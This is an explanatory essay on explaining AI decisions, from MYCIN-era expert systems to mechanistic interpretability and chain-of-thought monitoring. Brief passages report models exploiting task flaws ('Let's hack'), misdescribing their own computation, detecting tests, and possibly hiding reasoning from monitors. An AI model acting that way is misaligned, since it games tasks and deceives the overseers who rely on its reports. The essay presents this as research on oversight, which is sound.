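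LeCun replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering has almost always come before theory. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before a theory of flight. He said theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because the same attitude had led machine learning researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

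Rahimi softened his position within hours. He said the rigour he wanted was simple experiments and simple theorems that would help people learn. LeCun agreed that these are good, but warned that simple theorems about neural networks may not exist, just as there is no general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity.

LeCun's history is a strong argument against waiting for a theory before building anything. Neural networks succeeded where expert systems had stalled because their designers did not need to know how people recognise a giraffe. But LeCun's examples are all inventions that succeeded. Alchemists also worked without a theory, and when the theory came, it showed that some of their methods could never work. The history of the steam engine also does not justify using a system in a hospital before people know when it will fail.

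The two men were mostly arguing about why deep learning methods work in general. Why a network gave one patient a high risk score is a different question, and even a complete theory of training might not answer it. A method that explains individual scores might also contribute nothing to that theory.

### Feature vectors and symbols

Hinton's doubts about explanation also come from his theory of meaning. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he describes the symbolic view that understanding a sentence means translating it into an unambiguous logical expression that rules can then operate on. Hinton thinks that people and chatbots instead associate each word with a large set of active features, such as "animate" for "cat", and that the features of each word then change those of the others until they all fit together.

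A list of numbers that records how active each feature is in a word is called a feature vector. In today's language models, each layer adjusts these vectors. If we leave out several steps, the adjustment is

new **x**ᵢ = **x**ᵢ + Σ *a*ᵢⱼ **v**ⱼ

Here **x**ᵢ is the vector of word *i*, **v**ⱼ is what word *j* contributes, *a*ᵢⱼ is how strongly word *j* affects word *i*, and the sum runs over the words in the context. Take the word "May" in "Yesterday May slept badly", and suppose that it has just three features: month, woman's name and auxiliary verb. It might start at (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), because the word alone is ambiguous. If "slept" contributes (−0.4, 1.4, −0.8) with a strength of 0.5, and we ignore the other words, the result is (0.1, 0.9, 0.1), and "May" is now clearly a name. (The numbers are invented, and real vectors have thousands of entries that mostly lack names.)

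Hinton's example is the made-up word "scrummed" in "she scrummed him with the frying pan". Most people guess at once that she hit him, even without a definition, because only certain meanings fit with the other words.

If this is how networks represent meaning, a short list of reasons may leave out most of what matters. Suppose that 1,000 features each add 0.01 to a score, for a total of 10, and the network answers "yes" above 8. An explanation that names ten of the features accounts for only 0.1 of the 10 points. It would be true but nearly useless, and choosing a different ten would not help. This is why Hinton expects a demand for reasons to produce made-up stories, since in his view the simple rule that the questioner wants does not exist.

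Hinton links this theory to biology. In a 2023 interview quoted in *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, he says that symbolic reasoning is "clearly not at the core of biological intelligence". The essay suggests that neural networks probably succeed because their representations are so rich, not because they resemble brains. The argument about explanations requires only that the representations be rich.

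How widely this argument applies is an empirical question. Some networks rely on only a few features, like the classifier that took snow as a sign of wolves, and a short explanation of such a network can be nearly complete. Hinton himself illustrates features with words that everyone understands, such as "animate". If researchers could find and name the important features inside a network, they might describe how it works in human terms without reducing it to rules like MYCIN's. A conclusion reached by intuition can also have a justification that others can check. Mathematicians, for example, often guess a theorem before they can prove it.

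### Opposing a legal duty and opposing research

None of these three researchers argued against trying to understand neural networks. LeCun wrote in his reply to Rahimi that understanding "is a good thing" and that he had organised workshops to bring mathematicians into deep learning. Norvig wanted both explanations and checks on outputs. In 2018 Hinton objected to regulators who would insist on explanations, and in 2020 he objected to a law that would forbid the AI surgeon.

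The surgeon example is an argument against banning every system that cannot explain itself, but not against requiring developers to publish their test results. It is also a very weak argument against Rudin's milder proposal, which requires only a report on how well readable models do. The AI surgeon would remain legal under both of these requirements. Hinton's own position also requires some regulation, since someone has to run the experiments he wants in place of explanations.

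### Statements since 2023

LeCun's view seems to have changed least. In June 2023 he compared asking how to make human-level AI safe with asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one. This applies his 2017 argument that engineering comes first to safety.

Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, has come to share more of Hinton's concerns about the dangers of AI. In May 2023 he said he was "pretty much aligned" with them, though he considered himself more optimistic (Fortune, 2023). That October, the two men and 22 other experts called on governments and large technology companies to act, and asked for a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety (University of Toronto, 2023). Neither statement covers whether AI systems should have to explain their outputs.

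The change in Hinton is clearer. In 2018 he treated people's inability to explain neural networks as something to live with, but since 2023 he has described this lack of understanding as part of the danger. The Decoder reports that he said in May 2023 that developers should not scale the technology up further until they understand whether they can control it. In October he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that people had designed only the learning algorithm, and that "we don't really understand exactly how they do those things" when it comes to the networks it produces, as quoted in *It Has a Mind of its Own*. He also became suspicious of the industry's case against regulation, and R&D World quotes him as remarking that tobacco companies did not want regulation either.

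In the July 2025 One Decision interview, Hinton said that people can see what a language model is thinking because its chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers, is in English. He added that he would not be surprised if AI systems developed a language of their own that nobody could follow. He saw a value in written reasoning that is hard to find in his 2018 remarks, but he assumed that the text reflects the model's actual thinking.

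Hinton can, without contradiction, want researchers to understand and control powerful systems and still oppose a law that requires a reason for every output. But his worry now goes beyond what the testing he proposed in 2018 can address. A hospital can count an AI surgeon's failures and compare them with a human's, but nobody can measure in repeated trials how often a system more intelligent than people would escape their control, because people might not recover from the first failure. Anyone who takes that risk seriously has a reason to look inside the network, however well it performs in tests.

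## Explaining neural networks from the inside

Some deep learning researchers had begun looking inside networks long before Hinton changed his mind. They share the aim of understanding, but doubt that hand-written rules could ever do what networks do. In mechanistic interpretability, they try to work out the network's own computation from its internal activity, much as an engineer might work out what a program does from its machine code. They don't want an approximation like LIME's, which comes from experimenting on the network without looking inside it.

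Chris Olah started one of the first systematic efforts of this kind at Google and continued it at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recounts in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the early work dealt with image networks. Some of their units responded to things people can name, such as wheels, and a unit that detected cars took its input from wheel detectors active below the car. A saliency map could only have marked the wheels as important. In language models, however, most units responded to many unrelated words and ideas.

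### Features as directions

A network can represent more concepts than it has units, which researchers call superposition. It does this by giving each concept a pattern of activity across many units, so a single unit can respond to several unrelated concepts. The activity of *n* units is a list of *n* numbers, or a point in *n*-dimensional space, so each pattern is a direction in that space.

Suppose two units have to represent three concepts. "Texas" could have the direction (1, 0), "spider" (−0.5, 0.87) and "rhyme" (−0.5, −0.87). Activity of (2, 0) means "Texas" at a strength of 2. The first unit's activity changes with all three concepts, so it can't be named after just one of them, although each direction can. The arrangement works only if few concepts are active at once. If all three are active at a strength of 1, their directions add up to (0, 0) and the information is lost.

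Researchers don't know the directions in advance. To find them, they record the network's activity on a large amount of text and train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each recording from a few features:

*f*ᵢ = max(0, **w**ᵢ · **x** + *b*ᵢ)

**x̂** = Σ *f*ᵢ **d**ᵢ

Here **x** is the recorded activity, *f*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, **d**ᵢ is the feature's direction, and **x̂** is the rebuilt activity. Training adjusts the weights **w**ᵢ, the constants *b*ᵢ and the directions to minimise

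‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises using many features. A larger λ gives a shorter list of active features but a worse copy. LIME's formula has the same trade-off between closeness and brevity.

The features come without names, so a researcher or another language model reads the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a label. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

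### Tracing a single answer

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces these links in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. It uses a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

A language model alternates between two kinds of component. Attention moves information from one word to another, and groups of neurons process the information at each word. Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for the neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder, which has 30 million features. A sparse autoencoder copies activity, whereas a transcoder receives the neurons' input and imitates their output. For each prompt, the researchers kept the original model's attention pattern and added error terms wherever the substitute differed from the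 original. Leaving out constants, the input to any feature *t* is then a plain sum:

input to *t* = Σ *a*ₛ *w*ₛₜ + errors

where *a*ₛ is the activity of an earlier feature *s* and *w*ₛₜ is the strength of the connection between the two. If a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 4 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a strength of 0.5, it contributes 2. (These numbers are invented.) An attribution graph draws each contribution as an arrow. The researchers removed the weak arrows and grouped related features by hand.

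Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features that favour saying a capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin". This suggests that the model did not simply memorise a similar sentence.

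Because the graph describes the substitute, it is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it on the original. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". In these tests, changing an intermediate step changed the answer as the graph predicted. This is much better evidence than agreement between outputs, which was all that TREPAN's fidelity measured.

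The model used a less familiar method to add 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another worked like an entry in a memorised addition table, encoding the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They found the same features active in this longer prompt and no sign of the school method, so the reply was a sound justification of 95 but a false account of how the model had computed it. They attribute the mismatch to training, in which a model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, but learns to add through whatever weight adjustments reduce its errors.

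The team also gave the model a patient's symptoms and asked which question a doctor should ask next, so that the graph would show why the model chose that question, as MYCIN explained its own questions when a doctor typed WHY. The team calls this a proof of concept because the symptoms came straight from the textbook.

### Whether the symbols have come back

The Dallas graph reads like two of MYCIN's rules. If the city is Dallas, the state is Texas. If the state is Texas and the question asks for a capital, the answer is Austin. Replacing Texas with California works much as it would in a symbolic program. Training seems to have produced symbols that the designers did not build in.

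The resemblance is partial. In the giraffe program, "neck" had its meaning before anyone ran the program, whereas researchers name a feature only after seeing where it is active. Lindsey and colleagues describe their labels as very rough. One of their "Texas" features responds to law and government in Texas, which is irrelevant to this prompt but may matter in another. Someone who had seen the feature for adding 6 and 9 only in sums would not have guessed that it was also active in citations of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to work out that volume 36 appeared in 1995. Replacing it with the feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the model's answer to 1998.

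Short accounts also omit other routes to the answer. "Dallas" features favour "Austin" directly as well as through "Texas", so the two rules are true of the model but incomplete. Nobody can interpret the error terms, and the graphs don't explain the attention pattern. When the model had to find the opposite of "small", one crucial step worked by changing that pattern, which the graph could not show. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanism.

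A printed MYCIN rule is the same rule the program executes whenever it applies. But an attribution graph covers only one prompt, and it needs error terms and attention patterns from the original model to reproduce the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also admit that the word "feature" has no settled definition. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that philosophers should help the field clarify its concepts as an ongoing part of the research.

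### Words the model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, proposed a way of naming directions that leaves the researcher less choice. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds for each word in a model's vocabulary the direction that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. For each layer, they calculate

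*J* = average of ∂**h**(final) / ∂**h**(layer)

Here **h** is the model's activity, and the derivative measures how much each number in the final layer changes when a number in the earlier layer changes slightly. Backpropagation can calculate this, as it does for saliency maps. Averaging over positions in 1,000 texts removes effects peculiar to any one text. Multiplying a particular activity by *J*, and then by the table the model uses to turn final activity into words, gives a ranked list of words.

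For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 such questions, swapping the unstated step produced the matching answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the results of each step, 21, 42 and 49, reached the top of the list in that order.

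The words on these lists account for little of the network's activity. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activity that a handful of lens directions can express, and it never made up more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activity. Yet it had most of the influence on reasoning. In another set of 90 questions, they split the activity that represented the unspoken step into parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the much larger outside part. The 28% fell to 6% when they also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space.

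Many tasks don't depend on a model's J-space. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish. According to Anthropic's summary, a model without its J-space interacted normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

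These results give some support to a symbolic description of the steps people most often ask about. A symbol is useful because many operations can take it as input, and a single swap of France for China could change the capital, the language and the continent together. But success varied a good deal. Across 16 operations, the standard swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and a swap of double strength worked in 101. Swaps involving numbers worked least often, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or in a form the lens can't read. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Because the lens can output only words, finding words proves little by itself, so the evidence comes from the swaps. Most of this evidence concerns Anthropic's own models, although Hugging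 Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

Hinton argues that a short list of reasons must leave out most of what matters. If Gurnee and colleagues are right, his argument applies better to how a network produces fluent Spanish than to how it answers a question about the number of legs on a spider.

### Chain of thought as a partial window

Language models also write down some of their reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that developers should monitor this text for harmful intentions. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations wrote the paper together, and Hinton endorsed it.

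Their argument rests partly on how these models work. While a model produces one word, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers allow can't finish in one pass, so the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. For hard enough tasks, the model therefore needs the text as working memory. Adding 36 and 59 can be done in one pass, so the model didn't have to put its real method into words.

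Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Some wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task. Developers of reasoning models mostly reward the final answer, so training puts less pressure on the chain of thought to look harmless. Korbak and colleagues want an automated monitor to read the chain of thought and flag suspicious cases.

Korbak and colleagues claim much less for a model's written reasoning than MYCIN's builders claimed for a trace. A model may do the incriminating part of its reasoning without writing it down, and some harmful actions take little reasoning. The text could also become less useful to monitors. Longer training that rewards only results may make it drift away from English, training it to look good may hide what a monitor needs to see, and new designs may let models reason at length without words. Korbak and colleagues ask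 developers to measure how well monitors can use the text and to publish the results, but they would accept a small loss of readability for a much safer model.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two inexpensive measures that a language model can score: whether a reader can follow a chain of thought, and whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A model could write a chain of thought that scores well on both but differs from what it computed, and detecting this takes separate tests.

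### Scientist AI

Bengio would rather build a system whose purpose is to explain. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose "Scientist AI", which would have no goals of its own in the world. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would answer questions by weighing the theories. In the usual notation of probability, the answer is

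P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

where the sum runs over the theories. Take the pneumonia patients, with invented numbers. One theory is that asthma itself protects people from dying of pneumonia, and the other is that intensive care protects asthmatics. Suppose the system gives these theories probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and they predict a 5% and a 20% risk of death for an asthmatic who is sent home. The system's answer is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.5%. A doctor can see both theories and dispute the weights. The hospital records alone could not supply those weights, because both theories fit them.

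The system would give its explanation as a summary, and a person or another AI could ask why each step is justified. This resembles MYCIN's WHY command but adds the justifications that MYCIN lacked. Bengio and colleagues also want to use the system as a guardrail that estimates the harm another AI's action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

Scientist AI is a research plan, so it has no results to compare with those of the Dallas experiment. The plan relies on neural networks to approximate the probabilities of theories. People could read the theories, but to learn why the network gave one of them a probability of 0.9, they would still have to trust its explanation or look inside the network.

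### The dispute over ambition

In April 2025, Amodei argued that researchers were in a race to understand AI systems before the systems became overwhelmingly powerful. He wanted an "MRI for AI" that would probably reveal a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. He would "bet strongly" on having one within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027. As evidence of progress, he described an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others found it, some with interpretability tools. He opposed a law requiring such scans for the time being, because nobody yet knew what such a law should require.

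A month later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) advised people to assume that the project would fail. Their AI Frontiers essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compares a large network to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress the behaviour of a model whose weights fill terabytes into a paragraph. They argue that such a summary would leave out the rare cases in which systems are most dangerous.

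Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's weak results. Google DeepMind researchers spent months on one circuit in a model with 70 billion weights, and the components they found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, the company's researchers gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after the method did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott trace the field's appeal to a taste for tidy mechanisms, which its followers share with symbolic AI researchers. Symbolic researchers were once known as "neats", and those who worked on neural networks as "scruffies".

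Their argument about compression is strong against a summary of a whole model but weaker against an explanation of one answer, since the Dallas graph doesn't have to cover poetry. A safety scan, though, must cover rare cases. Their judgment that the returns were "roughly nonexistent" was harsh even then, and their list of failures leaves out the circuit-tracing work Anthropic had published seven weeks earlier. The alternative they favour, representation engineering, looks for patterns across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. It also works with directions in a network's activity, but doesn't try to trace every step.

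By the end of 2025, some of the field's leaders had lowered their aims. Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind that year, reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then announced that it had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to "pragmatic interpretability". The team was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own, and found that most existing techniques struggled with large models that act on their own and reason at length. It recommended that researchers choose a task that shows whether they have learned anything useful, such as discovering a goal hidden in a model, and try the simplest methods first, including reading the chain of thought. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on a Claude model that could tell when people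 were testing it. Simply adding or subtracting a direction in the model's activations had affected this awareness more than complex methods did.

The 2026 work on the J-space partly supports each side. It revealed unspoken steps in models much more capable than Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the returns are no longer close to nothing. In some safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" on the lens's word lists, and when they removed these representations, the model sometimes misbehaved in ways it had not before. Yet the lens is a fairly simple tool and reads only a small part of the network. It improves on an older tool that applied the model's output table directly to its middle layers.

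As of October 2026, hardly anyone in this dispute expects a complete account of a large model soon. The disagreement is mainly over how much can be concluded from partial accounts. A method that finds a dangerous intention inside a model is useful even if it misses others, but approving a model for use requires a method that rarely misses one. That is a stricter standard than Anthropic's 2027 goal of reliably detecting most problems. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their graphs would very probably miss important computations, so a search that found nothing would be only modest evidence that a model was safe. Gurnee and colleagues likewise describe their lens as approximate and incomplete.

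## How well symbolic systems explained themselves

People who built expert systems made some of the most damaging criticisms of traces like MYCIN's, even though such a trace looks like a fuller explanation than a graph of a few features. These criticisms began with an attempt to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules.

### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975. Three months later he wrote an essay about why he found one of its simplest rules so hard to understand. The rule barred the program from prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a child under 8. Clancey (1993) recalled in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

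He later built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students, and was surprised at how little the explanation facility could do for them. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, traced much of the trouble to reasons that nobody had stored. For tetracycline, the missing reasoning runs:

tetracycline in a young child → the drug settles in growing bones → the teeth turn permanently black → this is an undesirable change to the body → do not prescribe tetracycline

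MYCIN had only the two ends of this chain. It could report that it had rejected tetracycline because the patient was 5, but its rules contained nothing about teeth.

The omission matters most when a doctor has good reason to break the rule. If an infection could kill a child, a doctor who knows the rule is there to prevent black teeth may decide to prescribe the drug anyway. A doctor who sees only the rule can't tell whether the drug would discolor the child's teeth or be fatal.

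The specialists left these steps out because experienced doctors don't need to go through them. The chain from drug to teeth is the same for every patient. When Clancey's group asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, the doctors very often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. A rule can therefore be a fair record of how an expert thinks and still give a student no reason to believe it.

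Some rules need almost no justification. A program can explain why a male patient is not pregnant by citing a fact about the world. Rules about causes are harder to justify because the explanation has no natural end. A listener can ask how the drug settles in bone, and a few more questions lead to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey suggested stopping at something the listener already accepts, such as that black teeth are undesirable. The quality of an explanation therefore depends partly on the listener, and a trace is not adapted to the listener.

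He also noticed that a justification can be useful without being true. Medical students learned that bacteria "eat" glucose. Biologists had discredited this account, but it still helped students remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis.

To show that a program could supply justifications, Clancey describes one that restated the findings in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in an infection. For the rule linking alcoholism to the bacterium *Diplococcus*, its explanation was that an alcoholic may inhale organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs and has weaker defences against them. The reader still had to know that these bacteria normally live in the mouth and that the blood can carry them from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

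### A plan hidden in the order of clauses

The alcoholism rule, Rule 535, also conceals something else. It has five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five conditions hold, there is some evidence for *Diplococcus* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2). The order of the conditions doesn't change the rule's conclusions, but it does change the consultation, because MYCIN checked them from top to bottom and pursued each unknown one as a new goal. Conditions 1 and 3 make the program establish that the patient has meningitis, then that the meningitis is bacterial, and only then which bacterium is responsible. This is a diagnostic plan that works from the general to the specific. Condition 4 keeps the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, which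 it would do if a programmer swapped conditions 4 and 5.

None of this was recorded in the program. The rules did not even include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium. When a doctor typed WHY, the program printed the conditions as a plain list, without marking which were medical evidence and which were for planning or housekeeping.

In other places the order had no reason. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which reflected when they had been entered. In one consultation it asked in turn about neurosurgery, crowded housing, alcoholism, whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, two infections of the throat and ear, removal of the spleen, and burns. The trace was faithful to the program, but a student could learn bad habits from it.

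### NEOMYCIN and its general strategies

In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger (1981) rebuilt the system to separate its strategy from its medical facts. The facts included a hierarchy of diseases, rules about causes and evidence, and common knowledge such as the link between age and alcoholism. The strategy consisted of "meta-rules" for choosing what to do next, none of which mentioned a particular disease. Under one meta-rule, if two diseases under consideration differed in how they developed, the program should ask a question that told them apart.

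Under another meta-rule, the program pursues any unusual causes of a disease. For bacterial meningitis, it looks up "unusual causes" among its medical facts, adds the organisms it finds to its list of possibilities and investigates them. The same meta-rule would work for a different disease. In MYCIN, by contrast, the principle for weighing circumstantial evidence against laboratory results existed only as a pattern repeated in 40 pairs of rules.

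A program whose strategy is written down can explain why it asks a question at more than one level. For example, it asks about alcoholism because alcoholism weakens the body's defences, and it asks about weakened defences because they add unusual organisms to the list of possible causes. A student can also apply the second reason to patients who don't drink.

In a sample case, the user described a 4-year-old boy with double vision. NEOMYCIN classified this as a neurological sign, added meningitis to its list of possible diagnoses and asked how long the boy had had such signs. The answer, 13 days, counted as evidence for chronic over acute meningitis. MYCIN could not have begun this way, because it relied on the user to suspect meningitis.

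NEOMYCIN was a considerable improvement, but Clancey reports that the conversion took many hours with the people who wrote MYCIN's rules, because only they could explain what some of the conditions were for. The problem of hidden plans also recurred in NEOMYCIN's meta-rules. Their order made the program look at neighbouring diseases before subtypes, but no rule stated that preference. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the program also couldn't produce useful explanations by just translating its rules into English, as MYCIN had. A sentence about "two items on the list" helps a doctor only if the program names them.

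### XPLAIN and the record of how a program came about

William Swartout at MIT worked on the missing justifications. He used a program that advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at slightly too high a dose. In the spring of 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, and he answered them himself. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make the heart more sensitive to the drug. The program could not have given this answer. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* compares such a program to a cook who can bake a good cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

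The programmer had known the reasons, so Swartout looked for a way to keep them. His system, XPLAIN, wrote the advice program itself and recorded how it did so. It started with a medical model, a network of causes and effects. In the model, low potassium, high calcium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat.

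XPLAIN also had general principles of treatment. One of them says, in effect:

If a finding can cause the same danger as the drug, the system checks for the finding and reduces the dose if the finding is present.

The automatic programmer searched the model for everything that fitted this description. It found low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a piece of the advice program for each. It recorded each piece of code under the goal it served, up to the overall goal of administering digitalis. To justify a step, XPLAIN looked up the principle that had produced it and filled in the facts from the model.

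The two programs responded differently when users typed "why?". When the old program asked for the calcium level, it could only answer that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. When a user asked XPLAIN why it wanted the potassium level, it explained that low potassium and digitalis both increase the same tendency in the heart, so it would lower the dose if potassium was low. When the user then asked about calcium, XPLAIN gave a shorter answer and pointed out the parallel with potassium. It also left out the record-keeping steps that had cluttered the old program's explanations.

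XPLAIN came close to providing what MYCIN lacked, because the reasons it printed had shaped the program and were not just a plausible story added later. But the method requires a causal model and a computer that can write the program from it. Swartout set aside several difficulties of automatic programming, such as how to back out of a dead end, and his system reproduced major portions of the old program but not all of it. XPLAIN's justifications could show that a dose reduction followed from the model, but not that the model was right.

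In 1985 Robert Neches, Swartout and Johanna Moore extended the approach, which became known as Explainable Expert Systems. They argued that a record of a system's development helps people maintain the system as well as explain it. Clancey also came to see justifications as part of maintenance. By 1993 he wanted a rule's justification to record what had been wrong with the previous version and how people had been using it. He no longer thought of justifications as objective proof that a rule is correct.

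### Explanations that depart from the trace

A full justification can still be the wrong thing to tell a user. In seminars in 1979 and 1980, the MYCIN group reviewed some of the program's poor answers and found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had already come up in the conversation. MYCIN kept no record of the conversation, so the user had to state every question in full.

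Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argued that existing explanations suited the engineers who maintained a system much better than its users, because they did little more than list the system's steps. They proposed treating explanation as a second problem for a separate program to solve. Wick (1994) describes how this works in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*. The expert system solves the problem by whatever method suits it. The explanation program then takes some elements of that reasoning and looks for a plausible way to connect them, using further knowledge if necessary. If the original method is too complicated for the user, the explanation program can substitute a simpler one.

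One of MYCIN's rules divides the protein level in spinal fluid into five ranges and gives certainty factors for several kinds of meningitis in each. Clancey quotes an expert who says he thinks of a virus when the level is below 40, and of bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis when it is above 100. Most readers would prefer the expert's version, although it omits the levels between 40 and 100 and all the certainty factors.

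Wick defended the method by comparing it to how human experts work. They don't remember every detail of how they solved a problem, so they combine what they do remember with textbook knowledge. In *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (1993), Kühn and Birk applied the same idea to manufacturing. According to Wick, researchers at workshops in 1988 and 1990 had argued heatedly about whether explanation was a main task of an expert system or an addition to it. At the 1993 workshop, most supported treating it as a main task.

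Symbolic AI had post-hoc explanation more than twenty years before LIME. It also had the problem of faithfulness, because an explanation that substitutes simpler reasoning describes something the program did not do. Nirenburg and colleagues' complaint that explainable AI offers rationales which need not be the real reasons applies equally to this work. The symbolic version has the advantage that a developer who doubts a reconstructed explanation can compare it with the trace, whereas the only complete record of a neural network's computation is a list of arithmetic operations.

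### When the authors have gone

MYCIN had about 500 rules, and the people who wrote them met every week. Rules for public benefits can be much older, and many people have worked on them. Berkouk and colleagues cite Denis Merigoux's 2023 report on French administrations that can no longer explain their own allowance calculations after decades of changes in the law. French law nevertheless requires them to be able to explain such decisions to the people concerned.

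On this account, the causes are mainly organisational. To explain a symbolic program, someone has to recover what its programmers knew and intended, and a large program seldom has a single author or intention. A computer could print an exact list of the rules it had applied to a family's allowance, but the list would not show the family which change in the law a condition came from, or whether that condition was a mistake. Berkouk and colleagues describe the report in only a few lines and do not say how common the problem is.

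The same decay had begun in MYCIN within a few years. The term "significance" originally referred to an organism that deserved treatment, but its meaning widened over time to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in a sample. The program still gave correct advice, but its rules became harder to read and change. Clancey at first hoped that a better representation would prevent such drift, but later concluded that drift is a normal part of how representations change.

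He also concluded that a program is a "glass box" only to a community whose members know what its terms mean and how people use them. If he is right, a rule-based program can become opaque when those people retire, even if its code never changes.

### Conditions that make no difference

Even a short, well-maintained set of rules can give a misleading account of a decision. In *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), Yacine Izza, Alexey Ignatiev and Joao Marques-Silva showed this for decision trees, which many people consider the most readable kind of model. The usual explanation of a tree's answer lists every condition on the path from the top of the tree to that answer. Izza and colleagues compared this path with what logicians call an abductive explanation.

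Suppose that a model *f* receives the inputs *v*₁ to *v*ₙ and gives the output *f*(*v*). A set *S* of those inputs is an abductive explanation if

for every possible case *x*: if *x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ for all *i* in *S*, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*v*)

and if dropping any member of *S* would break this guarantee. In other words, the inputs in *S* settle the answer whatever the others are, and none of them is superfluous.

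Take an invented tree for deciding whether to admit a patient to hospital:

- If the patient has a fever, check the blood oxygen. If it is low, admit the patient. If it is not, admit a patient who is confused and send others home.
- If the patient has no fever, check the blood oxygen. If it is low, admit the patient. If it is not, send the patient home.

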